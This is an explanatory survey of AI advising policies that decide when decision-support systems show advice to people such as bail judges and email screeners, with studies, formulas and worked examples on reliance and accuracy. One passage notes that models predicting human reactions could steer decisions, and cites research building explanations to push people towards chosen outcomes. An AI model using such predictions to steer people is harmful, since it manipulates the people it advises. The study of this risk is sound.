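# AI advisers that choose when to show their advice

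## Why an AI adviser might withhold its advice

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, lenders and judges all use such systems. Most of them give always-on advice, which means the AI produces a recommendation for every case and the screen always displays it. The alternative is an advising policy, a rule that determines, for each case, whether to show AI advice and in what form. Researchers study advising policies because they have found that people sometimes decide better without the advice, and they try to predict when.

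### A judge and a risk score

At a first appearance hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge must either release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The choice depends on the risk that the person, if released, would miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk score, uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to score each risk separately. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. The scores do not use race or gender.

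Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), analysed a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in about 25% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but it left the judge's error rate unchanged. Letting the PSA decide alone would not have helped the county either, because it would have set cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

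In the 2024 preprint of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial to estimate when the judge should see the PSA, with new crime as the outcome to predict. The resulting advising policy withholds the recommendation in the vast majority of cases. It shows the recommendation only when the scores for a missed court date and a new crime are fairly high and the PSA also flags a risk of violence. This policy lowers the error rate by only 0.01 compared with never showing the PSA, so withholding the recommendation was a reasonable default for this judge.

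### Reliance and how it goes wrong

Reliance is how far a person's final decision depends on the advice. It is observable behaviour, whereas *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation when that recommendation differs from the person's own prior judgement. The definition excludes cases where the two agree, because nobody can tell which one the person followed. A simpler measure is adherence, the share of cases with displayed advice in which the final decision matches the advice. Adherence can overstate reliance because it includes cases in which the person would have made the same decision without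 the advice. The Dane County judge's adherence was about 75%, but the judge agreed with the PSA 70% of the time without seeing it.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. People usually hope that a human-AI team will achieve complementarity, where the human with AI support does better than either the human or the AI alone. In many experiments, teams don't achieve this. Guo and colleagues note that when the AI is more accurate than the human, the team often does worse than the AI alone.

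A person and an AI working as a team often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests under-reliance, because the team would have done better if the person had followed the AI more. Yet when researchers count the team's errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance. Guo and colleagues explain how both can happen by splitting the loss into two parts. The first comes from following the advice too often or too rarely overall. The second, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases, which can happen even when the person accepts the right proportion of recommendations. An advising policy is mainly meant to reduce discrimination loss by hiding advice where it would mislead.

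### How good advice can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 70. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 20, only the person in 10, and neither in the remaining 10. Advice can correct at most 20 of the person's decisions and make at most 10 wrong. Someone who follows it half the time, whether it is right or wrong, gains 10 correct decisions, loses 5 and gets 75 right. But someone who follows it in only 4 of the 20 cases where it would help, and in 6 of the 10 where it would hurt, gets 68 right, which is worse than working alone even though the AI is right in 10 more cases than the person.

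People do sometimes follow advice in this perverse way. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 1,156 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to play a part of the judge's role. Each read short profiles of 40 real defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that the defendant would be rearrested or miss court if released. Courts had in fact released all of these defendants, so the outcomes were on record. The score for each estimate was

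1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The algorithm averaged 0.803 and people without it 0.750. Green and Chen tried five ways of presenting the algorithm's estimate. In three of them its influence on people was weaker where its estimate was better, and in the other two the quality of the estimate made no detectable difference.

Almost every way of presenting the advice still raised the average score. The exception was when participants learned the true outcome after each case. They scored 0.751, no better than people with no algorithm, apparently because the yes-or-no feedback pushed their own estimates towards 0% and 100%.

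Participants did best when they committed to an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Their average rose from 0.772 before the advice to 0.782 after it. Because this condition recorded both estimates, Noti and Chen (2023) could reanalyze the data in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* to see what the advice did in each case. In 66% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36% it was strictly more accurate, and in 32% of those cases the person's estimate got worse after they saw the algorithm's.

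Because each outcome is either 0 or 1, two estimates can be equally accurate only if they are the same number. So in 30% of the predictions the algorithm gave the same estimate as the person, and in 34% its estimate was closer to the truth and worth copying. The damaged estimates make up about one in nine of all predictions. Comparing averages does not reveal these losses because there was still a gain on average.

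The reanalysis overstates what a real policy could save, because it judges each estimate with hindsight. Suppose a person answers 0% for everybody and an algorithm answers 30% for everybody. Among the 300 defendants in the experiment, 32.3% committed a violation, so the person would be closer to the truth in roughly two cases out of three. But the person's average score would be 0.68, against the algorithm's 0.78, because the scoring penalises confident errors heavily. Some of the 36% must be cases where the person was closer by luck, and no system could pick those out in advance.

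On some tasks, showing advice every time lowers people's average accuracy. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, used data from people who sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. People classified about 79% of emails correctly on their own and about 76% when a model advised them on every email. With noisy photographs, however, a short list of likely labels raised accuracy from about 77% to about 85%. Whether constant advice helps therefore depends on the task, and a designer cannot determine this from the model's own accuracy.

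When an AI always shows its advice, the person also has to catch its mistakes. Green and Chen found no condition in which participants could reliably judge either their own accuracy or the algorithm's. In the condition where participants could revise a first estimate, those who happened to see the algorithm perform better rated it as less accurate. The participants were laypeople, and judges may do better. Still, this result is the basis for Noti and Chen's proposal that the system do the monitoring instead of the person.

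Even harmless advice takes effort to weigh. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI findings because they found it too much work to reconcile them with their own.

### Deferring, abstaining and advising

Two older designs also keep the AI out of some decisions, and it is easy to confuse them with advising policies.

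In learning to defer, the system assigns each case to either the model or a human to decide. A court using this design would let the PSA settle some hearings and send the rest to the judge. The designer has to know whether the PSA or the judge is more likely to be right, but not how the judge would react to the PSA's recommendation, because the judge never has to weigh it. This design can't be used where the law requires a human to decide every case, as with bail. Giacchetta and colleagues contrast it with an advising policy, which allocates information instead of cases and leaves every decision to the human.

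A model that abstains gives no answer when its own confidence is low. Many language models are now trained to do this rather than guess. Wolczynski and colleagues use "AI abstention" as an umbrella term that also covers advising policies, but a rule that depends only on the model differs from one that also depends on the person. Under many abstention rules, a model with a 60% chance of being right would withhold its answer, though it could help someone whose own chance is 40%. And a model that is 95% sure adds nothing if the person would have given the same answer anyway.

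Giacchetta and colleagues tested a rule based on uncertainty alone. Unlike abstention, it showed people advice on the cases that a classifier found hardest. On the emails, accuracy fell steadily as the rule showed more advice, and it never rose above the level people reached with none. A policy that estimated how advice would affect people's errors did better, with accuracy peaking at about 81% when the budget allowed advice on 30% of emails. They conclude that the difficulty of a case is a poor guide to whether advice will improve the decision. On the photographs, where advice was usually welcome, the uncertainty rule came closer to the other policy, but matched it only when nearly every case came with advice.

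Only an advising policy rests on a prediction about the human. In its full form, it predicts what the person would decide without advice, what they would decide with it, and the gain from showing it, which is the expected reduction in their error. Existing systems simplify this. Noti and Chen's policy uses the person's first estimate to predict whether the algorithm's estimate is more accurate, but does not predict how the person will respond to it. The policy of Giacchetta and colleagues does predict the response, but for an average member of a group rather than a particular individual.

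A system that can predict how people will react to advice could also exploit those reactions to steer them. It would choose what to show in order to produce a particular decision, whether or not that left the person better informed. The same predictions can be used to help people or to steer them, so the objective the designer sets matters a great deal.

### What a policy can choose from

The simplest policies choose between showing a recommendation and hiding it, but there are more possibilities. In a bail hearing or a similar decision, a system could do any of the following:

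- Show the recommendation, as always-on advice does in every case.
- Withhold it, so that the judge decides from the file alone. If the judge knows the rule behind the silence, the silence itself carries information. Wolczynski and colleagues stress that users interpret a missing recommendation in the light of what they have heard about the system.
- Show it on request. The person then decides when help is worth having, perhaps within a limit. In one arm of their user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues let participants ask for help on at most 6 or 14 cases out of 20.
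- Show an explanation only, for instance the facts in the file that raise or lower the risk, and leave the person to draw the conclusion.
- Narrow the options with a prediction set, a short list of candidate answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. This offers little when the only choices are bail and bond. It offers much more in the photograph task, which had 16 possible labels.

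A system can wait for the person's first estimate, as Noti and Chen's does, and observe the unassisted decision directly, but the person must then work through every case before getting any help. A system that acts earlier saves them that work but has to predict what they would have decided.

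## Predicting how a person will decide with and without advice

An advising policy needs a model of the person who will decide. For yes-or-no decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a simple one, which links the person's accuracy alone to their accuracy with advice. Call the person's accuracy alone *p* and the AI's accuracy *q*, and assume that they err independently. Let *h* be the chance that a person who is wrong accepts correct advice, and *f* the chance that a person who is right accepts wrong advice. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

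*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qh*.

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rejects bad advice, and where good advice corrects the person. A general readiness to accept advice raises both *h* and *f*, whereas skill at telling good advice from bad raises *h* and lowers *f*. Some models leave out this distinction. *When not to help* (2025) assumes that the advice is always correct and models only whether the person follows it. A policy based on this assumption could not identify advice that would do harm.

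Nobody can directly observe how a person decides the same case both with and without advice, because someone who has seen the advice can no longer judge the case as if they hadn't. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore compare people who judged a given email or photograph with advice to other people who judged it without. The comparison works only if the two groups are alike and advice on one case doesn't affect how people handle the next.

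### What the system can observe

A person's record on similar cases is the obvious guide to whether they need help. No extra work is needed where an organisation already stores past decisions along with the right answers. Otherwise the person has to work through a set of training cases, as *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) proposes for its rule-based adviser. In some fields the right answer is also hard to obtain. For example, a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have missed the hearing.

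If a person must answer the current case before seeing advice, they have to put in the full effort of deciding, and answering first can also change how they treat the advice. Li, Lu and Yin (2024) note in *Decoding AI's Nudge* that asking for an answer first can reduce over-reliance, though it may increase under-reliance. Data collected this way may therefore not show how people would respond to advice that appears immediately.

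People can report their confidence with one extra click, but they need to have an answer first. Wolczynski and colleagues draw on earlier findings that confident people are less likely to accept advice that contradicts them. But people judge their own accuracy poorly, so their confidence predicts whether they will accept advice better than it predicts whether they should. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users instead rate their trust in the AI after each problem. The hypothesis is that this rating predicts whether they will accept the next recommendation they disagree with.

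Software can easily log response times and mouse movements without asking the person anything. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links high over-reliance to switching to the chatbot's page, scrolling once, and going straight back to click an answer. Such signals are ambiguous, since a fast response may come from an expert or from someone who isn't trying. Many also appear only after the person has seen the advice, which is too late to help decide whether to show it in that case.

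A person's traits need to be measured only once. A short questionnaire measures need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Li and colleagues used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Recommendations shown immediately influenced the most reflective people more than they influenced intuitive thinkers. Li and colleagues suggest that the reflective people had noticed how accurate the AI was. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that over-reliance may have several causes, not just a lack of thought.

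### Classifiers of human error

The most direct approach is to train one classifier to predict when people make mistakes without advice, and another to predict when they make mistakes with it. Giacchetta and colleagues refine this by predicting separate error rates for each possible true answer. Suppose an email has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Without advice, people would miss 40% of such emails if they were fraudulent and wrongly flag 10% if they were legitimate, so their expected error is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. If advice halves the rate of missed fraud but doubles the rate of false alarms, the expected error rises to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.20, so the advice makes the decision slightly worse even though it catches more fraud.

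Giacchetta and colleagues also tried a single model in which the presence of advice was just another input. On the emails, it estimated a small benefit from advice in almost every case, so there was almost never a reason for a policy using the model to withhold advice.

A single model can predict better when it has more information. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, asked workers to type out distorted characters from an image or hand the image to an AI. Workers sometimes saw the AI's confidence before choosing. The neural network uses the worker's whole history: the earlier images, which ones came with a confidence figure, who handled each, and whether the worker's own answers matched the AI's. It estimates the chance that the worker will hand over the current image with and without the confidence figure displayed. The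 network predicts only whether the worker will rely on the AI, so the system needs a separate estimate of whether the AI will be right.

### Models of how people weigh advice

Researchers use behavioural data to estimate how much weight people give to advice. The data would be unnecessary if designers could assume that people treat a recommendation as evidence of a certain strength, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) warns that people may not do so when they can't see how the algorithm works.

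In Li and colleagues' experiment, people judged from six facts, such as age and blood glucose, whether a patient had diabetes. The model starts with people who had no advice and represents their judgement as

P(diabetes) = sigmoid(*w* · *x*),

where *x* lists the patient's facts, *w* is the weight the person gives to each, and the sigmoid function converts the total into a probability. A recommendation then shifts the weights. If the AI recommends "diabetes" with confidence *c*, *w* becomes *w* + *c*δ, and if it recommends "no diabetes", *w* becomes *w* − *c*δ. The model estimates δ for each person. A positive δ means that they lean towards the advice and a negative δ that they lean away from it.

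The same approach applies to other forms of help. When the person has already given a first answer, the model discards weights that would have produced a different answer. It estimates one shift for when the AI agrees with the person and another for when it disagrees. When the system only highlights the two most influential facts, the model estimates how much more the person focuses on those facts than on the rest.

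Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use a small neural network instead. Its inputs are the case, the recommendation, and the contribution that the explanation assigns to each fact. The network requires fewer assumptions about how people reason but is harder to interpret. Li and Yin built it to find explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision.

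These models predict a choice between two options. When people choose an amount, they can follow advice part of the way. In the pension experiment of *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants moved their portfolios in the recommended direction but still relied considerably on their first judgement, and often made further changes the AI had not suggested.

### Inferring a hidden reliance strategy

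When people see the advice together with the case, an answer that matches the advice may mean that they relied on it or that they would have given the same answer anyway. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with a cognitive model, which describes the mental steps behind a decision. Participants classified noisy images, alternating between blocks with and without AI help.

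The model first uses the unaided blocks to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, much as examiners do with test questions. From these it calculates the chance *p* that a given person would label a given image correctly alone. It then assumes that a person who sees advice still forms a private answer, keeps it if the AI agrees, and otherwise switches with probability *s*. When the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is

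*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

If a person would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when the AI is right, then *s* is 0.5. The model lets *s* vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. The person's confidence is not observed in the aided blocks, so the model infers it from what they reported in the unaided blocks.

Tejeda and colleagues checked the method with a second experiment in which people answered before seeing the advice, so the researchers could see when they switched their answers. The inferred strategies closely tracked the observed ones. The method doesn't require people to answer twice, but it does require them to do some work unaided, and it needs images that people have classified both with and without help.

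### Compliance and the decision without a recommendation

Designers often have only records of how people decided before the system existed. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) works out what designers can and can't learn from such records. It uses the potential-outcomes framework from causal inference, which describes what would happen under each possible treatment, including those nobody tries.

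Their example is a manager deciding whether to hire an applicant. An algorithm recommends hiring, recommends against it, or makes no recommendation. The manager's decisions in these three situations can form eight patterns, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four types:

- Ignore: the manager makes the same decision in all three.
- Comply: the manager follows either recommendation.
- Defy: the manager does the opposite of either recommendation.
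- Change: the manager makes one decision without a recommendation and the other whenever there is one, whatever it is.

The next assumption is that a recommendation never pushes the manager away from the recommended action. This rules out defying and changing, which would make sense mainly if the algorithm were badly designed. Two facts then describe the manager completely: whether they would comply, and what they would decide without a recommendation.

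McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the active decision, which the manager makes when the algorithm withholds its recommendation, from the unassisted decision, which the manager would make if there were no algorithm. The two can differ because the manager may learn something from a missing recommendation or put more effort into those cases. Records from before the algorithm contain only unassisted decisions, so they don't show whether managers follow its recommendations. Compliance may also depend on the algorithm as a whole, since a recommendation to hire means little if every applicant gets one.

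### The hiring experiment

To test the framework, McLaughlin and Spiess had 1,083 online participants each make 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew the role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All of the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Either piece of information, used perfectly on its own, gives the right decision 76% of the time. Participants could consult a chart showing how role and type together determined quality, but they never learned whether their decisions were right.

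| Algorithm | Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject A; hire B, C, D and E | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject A; hire D and E; none for B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject A and E; hire D; none for B and C | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Reject A and E; hire B, C and D | 81.6% |

The predictive algorithm makes the best decisions it can on its own. The complementary algorithm differs only on type E. Most type E applicants are good only because the group includes engineers, whom people can be expected to hire anyway. The complementary algorithm therefore advises against type E and relies on participants to overrule it for engineers, which they generally did. It would be less accurate than the predictive algorithm if it decided alone, but it was more than five points better as an adviser.

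This is good evidence for designing advice around people's responses, but weaker evidence for withholding it, since the best algorithm gave a recommendation every time. Complementary triage would have been best for perfectly rational participants. In practice, its result did not differ significantly from that of the simpler complementary algorithm, perhaps because people decided erratically without advice and found the more complex rule harder to use. Participants' understanding of their algorithm also mattered. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, and the differences between algorithms were mostly not significant in this group.

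McLaughlin and Spiess could design these algorithms because they knew exactly what participants knew. They also worked out what they would have recommended using only the control group's decisions. The answer depends on how much more likely people are to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have been wrong than when they would have been right. Under the most cautious assumption, the algorithm's only recommendation is to hire type D. As the assumed ratio rises, the method produces the predictive algorithm and eventually the complementary one. The control data can't show which ratio is correct, so the designer has to test recommendations on people to find out.

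### How accurate the predictions are

The figures below give the share of human decisions that each model predicted correctly in data held back from training.

| Study | Decision | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Diabetes, no advice | 53 | 67.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Diabetes, immediate recommendation | 50 | 80.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Diabetes, recommendation after a first answer | 53 | 82.5% |
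| Li and colleagues | Diabetes, explanation only | 46 | 71.5% |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | Hand an image to the AI or not | 151 | 81.6% |
| Li and Yin | Income above $50,000 | 78 | 74% |
| Li and Yin | Reoffending within two years | 80 | 79% |
| Li and Yin | Biased text | 72 | 65% |
| Li and Yin | Toxic text | 42 | 76% |

These are all choices between two options, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predicting that people always follow the advice is a tougher baseline, because its accuracy equals the rate at which they follow it. That prediction would have been right about 75% of the time for the Dane County judge, so an accuracy of 74% or 79% may reflect little knowledge of the individual. Fukuchi and Yamada's figure is also slightly inflated because it comes from the best point in training.

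In some settings, simple models predict people's decisions nearly as well as Li and colleagues' model, or better. When people saw a recommendation immediately, Li and colleagues' model scored 80.0% and the best standard method scored 76.8%. When the person's first answer was known, the gap narrowed to 82.5% against 81.2%. When people saw only explanations, ordinary logistic regression did better than Li and colleagues' model, scoring 72.8%.

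The weakest diabetes result, 67.3%, is for predicting the unassisted decision, which a policy has to do if it chooses whether to show advice before the person decides. This result isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it describes an average person while the others were fitted to individuals. But a policy compares the predicted decisions with and without advice, and an error in either prediction can make harmful advice look helpful. Such errors affected Giacchetta and colleagues' policy on the emails, which increasingly showed advice that it wrongly predicted would help as the budget grew past 30%.

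### New users and people who change

When a new user has no history, the system can start from the average person, as Li and colleagues do, and then adjust. They estimated each participant's response to advice from 15 decisions, and accuracy fell only slightly when they used fewer. The accuracy of logistic regression, which had to learn about each person from scratch, fell much faster. *Mix and Match* replaces the single average with several types of decision-maker and infers from a few decisions which type a person resembles. A system could also begin with probe questions, which *Adjust for Trust* describes as an existing way to estimate how likely someone is to over-rely on advice later.

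The diabetes model treats every decision separately, but people also change as they use a system. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023), accounts for this with a hidden Markov model that assumes a person moves between three levels of trust, which nobody can observe. Survey answers and the first case predict the starting level. After each decision, the chance of moving to another level depends on whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its advice. The current level then helps predict whether they will accept the next recommendation.

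Li and colleagues fitted the model to data from 245 people who each made 20 income predictions, and it predicted their reliance on advice better than methods without a hidden trust level. But participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas a judge setting bail waits weeks or months to find out and a doctor may never find out. The survey also came at the end of the experiment, and a working system would need the answers before the first case.

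More detailed models of how a person's mind changes soon become impractical. *More Than Irrational* (2025) considers an AI that tracks a person's beliefs and mental limits while it helps them. Calculating these exactly is infeasible because the number of mental states the person might be in grows with every step, and the AI would have to simulate their thinking in each one.

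## The rule for showing advice: expected gain in the final decision

Once a system can predict how people decide with and without advice, it can compare the two for each case. For a case with features *x*, let *r*₀(*x*) be the expected error of the final decision if the person sees no advice, and *r*₁(*x*) the expected error if they see it. The gain from showing advice is

*g*(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*).

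Giacchetta and colleagues call this the value of information and base their advising policy on it.

The designer has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. The earlier email example gave a missed fraud and a false alarm the same weight, and advice raised the expected error from 0.19 to 0.20. If a missed fraud has five times the weight of a false alarm, then with the same predictions about the person, advice lowers the expected loss from 0.67 to 0.44, so the system should show it.

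### From the gain to a rule

Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the policy shows advice on a case and 0 if it doesn't. The average error under the policy is

*R*(*d*) = E[*r*₀(*x*)] − E[*d*(*x*) *g*(*x*)],

where E means the average over all cases. The first term is the error if nobody ever sees advice, which the policy can't change. The second is the total effect of the advice it does show. To make this as large as possible, the policy should show advice whenever the gain is positive and withhold it whenever the gain is negative.

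Suppose there are two equally common types of case:

| Type of case | Error alone | Error with advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | +15 points |
| B | 10% | 18% | −8 points |

Never showing advice gives an average error of 25%, always showing it gives 21.5%, and showing it only on type A gives 17.5%. A trial that compared only the first two policies would favour always showing advice and miss more than half of the possible improvement.

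Sometimes a system can show advice on only a limited share of cases, *B*. It should then start with the case that has the largest gain and work down the list until it reaches the limit or the gains stop being positive. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that this is the best possible policy. Formally, it shows advice when *g*(*x*) is at least

λ* = max(0, *q*),

where *q* is the gain that a share *B* of cases exceed. The theorem assumes that gains vary continuously, which rules out ties. In the example, where there are ties, a budget of 25% would cover half of the type A cases, and it wouldn't matter which half. The average error would be 21.25%, slightly better than always-on advice achieves with four times as much advice. With a budget of 80%, the policy would still show advice on only half of all cases.

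The proof treats λ as a penalty for each display of advice. The penalty rises until the policy shows exactly as much advice as the budget allows. If the policy would show less than that even without a penalty, λ stays at zero.

The same reasoning applies to the effort of reading advice. If that effort is as bad as an error of size *c*, the system should show advice only when the gain exceeds *c*. Wolczynski and colleagues found that always advising was optimal when people accepted only advice that improved the result and considering it took no effort. When the effort varies between cases, the system should rank cases by gain per unit of effort, just as *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) ranks them by gain per unit of cost for treatments in general.

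### How information can have a negative value

In classical decision theory, free information never makes a decision worse on average, because an ideal reasoner can ignore anything unhelpful. Real people can misuse it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that for squared error and some related measures, the gain splits into two parts:

gain = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it.

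The first part is what an ideal reasoner would gain from the advice on top of what the person already knows, and it is never negative. The second part measures how far the person's decisions are from that ideal.

People can misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose someone estimates a quantity that varies around a known average with a variance of 1, and has one measurement whose error also has a variance of 1. The best estimate is halfway between the average and the measurement, and its expected squared error is 0.50. An AI then reports the same measurement. The report adds no information, but a person who mistakes it for a second, independent measurement will move their estimate to two-thirds of the way from the average to the measurement. This raises the expected squared error to about 0.56.

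In the model of Amin and colleagues, advice helps even people who double-count evidence they share with the AI, as long as the AI draws mostly on evidence they lack. If more of the evidence overlaps, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and withholding its advice is best until the AI becomes good enough that the benefit of its advice outweighs the harm from double counting.

Advice can also change what people do before they decide. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who sees advice and then chooses how much more information to pay for. Even if this choice is rational, the final decision can be worse than it would have been without the advice.

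### Why two simpler rules fail

A simpler rule is to show advice when the AI is more likely to be right than the person. This requires no prediction of how the person will respond, but the response can determine whether the advice helps. The formula from *Beyond AI advice* makes this clear. With *p* and *q* for the accuracies of the person and the AI, and *h* and *f* for the chances that the person accepts advice that would correct or mislead them, the gain in accuracy is

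gain = (1 − *p*)*qh* − *p*(1 − *q*)*f*.

If people accept correct and wrong advice equally often, *h* and *f* are equal and the gain becomes *h*(*q* − *p*). The simpler rule then identifies which cases have a positive gain, but it can rank them wrongly. An AI that is 20 points more accurate than the person adds only 2 points if the person accepts its advice 10% of the time, while one that is 5 points more accurate adds 4 points if they accept it 80% of the time. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) therefore models the chance of acceptance as varying with the situation and the recommended action.

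When *h* and *f* differ, the simpler rule can also get the sign of the expected gain wrong. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, *Beyond AI advice* found that when advice contradicted people, they adopted it in 34% of cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. That makes *h* 0.34 and *f* 0.20. With these values, advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time to about 81%, but the simpler rule would withhold it. If the same person were instead twice as likely to accept wrong advice as correct advice, the AI would have to be right more than about 89% of the time for its advice to help.

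The formula assumes that the person either keeps their answer or adopts the AI's. If they can combine the evidence, an AI that is no better than they are can be more useful than the formula implies. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1%, which may be enough to justify treatment.

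The uncertainty rule fails for a different reason, which is that advice may not make a difficult case any easier. If people make errors 45% of the time alone and 44% of the time with advice, showing it gains almost nothing. Showing advice should take priority on an easier case where it cuts the error rate from 15% to 5%.

An uncertainty measure also can't be negative, so it doesn't indicate when the system should stop. In Giacchetta and colleagues' benchmarks, the uncertainty-based rule always used its whole budget, even on the emails.

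### What estimation errors can cost

With the true gains, the policy could never do worse than showing no advice. In practice it has to use estimates. Call the estimated gain *ĝ*(*x*) and its error ε(*x*) = *ĝ*(*x*) − *g*(*x*). Let ‖ε‖ be the typical size of this error, calculated as the square root of the average squared error over all cases. If the policy shows advice on a share *B̂* of cases and uses the threshold λ̂, Giacchetta and colleagues prove that

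*R*(estimated policy) − *R*(never showing) ≤ √*B̂* ‖ε‖ − λ̂*B̂*.

The possible harm increases with the estimation error and falls to zero as the policy shows advice less often. A higher threshold adds a safety margin by limiting advice to cases where the estimated gain is substantial. Suppose the typical error is 0.10 and the policy shows advice on 25% of cases. With a threshold of zero, it could do up to 5 percentage points worse than never showing advice. If all of those cases meet a threshold of 0.20, it can't do worse than never showing advice.

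The proof relies on the fact that when the policy withholds advice, the outcome is the same as under a policy of never showing it. Mistaken estimates in those cases therefore cause no loss in this comparison. The policy can do harm only by showing advice when the true gain is negative, which happens only if it overestimates the gain by more than the threshold.

A second bound compares the estimated policy with the ideal one, which knows the true gains and has the same budget. If the ideal policy shows advice on a share *B** of cases, then

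*R*(estimated policy) − *R*(ideal policy) ≤ √(*B** + *B̂*) ‖ε‖.

If both policies show advice on 25% of cases and the typical error is again 0.10, the estimated policy is at most about 7 points worse. The actual loss may be much smaller, because it comes only from cases where the two policies disagree. For example, estimating a gain of 0.15 as 0.30 does no harm if both policies show the advice.

A designer can't calculate either bound for a real system, because that would mean knowing the true gain in every case. The bounds are more useful as a guide to design. When the estimates are poor, the system should show less advice and require a larger estimated gain before showing it.

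### Estimating the error for each possible answer

As in the email example, Giacchetta and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each possible right answer. For either condition, with or without advice,

*r*(*x*) = Σ P(*y* is the right answer) × P(the person is wrong, if *y* is right),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. One classifier estimates the first probability from the case itself. A neural network for each condition estimates the second, with one output per possible answer. For the photographs it has 16 outputs. A training photograph of a dog adjusts only the "dog" output directly, but all the outputs share the network's earlier layers, so they also learn from one another's cases.

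This helps when advice affects some kinds of mistake more than others. For example, advice may greatly help people recognise dogs but not clocks. A model with a single output would have to learn this difference without an explicit signal that it matters.

Giacchetta and colleagues compared the class-by-class method with a simpler pair of models that predict one overall error rate for each condition. They first used 10,000 artificial cases, in which statistical models simulated the people. With two possible answers, the class-by-class method levelled off at about 85% accuracy and the simpler pair at about 83%.

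On real decisions the advantage was less consistent. The class-by-class method reached the highest peak on both the emails and the photographs, but the simpler pair did better on emails at budgets of 70% or more (about 79% against 78%) and on photographs at some small budgets.

### Results on emails and photographs

The benchmarks use 1,000 emails and 1,200 noisy photographs. Giacchetta and colleagues trained the policy on most of these items and tested it on 200 emails and 241 photographs. For each test item, the policy chose whether to count an answer given with advice or one given without.

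On the emails, the selective policy peaked at 81% with a budget of 30%, compared with 79% for no advice and 76% for constant advice. Without a binding budget, it showed advice on about 53% of the emails and scored about 78%, slightly below never showing advice, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. A tighter budget can't improve the ideal policy, but it improved this one by limiting advice to the largest estimated gains. This fits the first bound, since the threshold was zero at budgets of 70% or more, which left no safety margin.

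On the photographs, constant advice led to 85% accuracy. The selective policy exceeded that with a budget of 70% and reached about 86% with a budget of 90%, so its main benefit here was similar accuracy with less advice.

The advice was a short list of labels, produced by a method designed to include the right label 95% of the time. When Giacchetta and colleagues raised the target to 99%, the lists became longer, and for 387 of the 1,200 photographs they contained all 16 labels and so gave people no information. Constant advice then reached only about 80.5% accuracy, and no policy clearly beat it. With a target of 98%, the selective policy still matched constant advice on half the budget.

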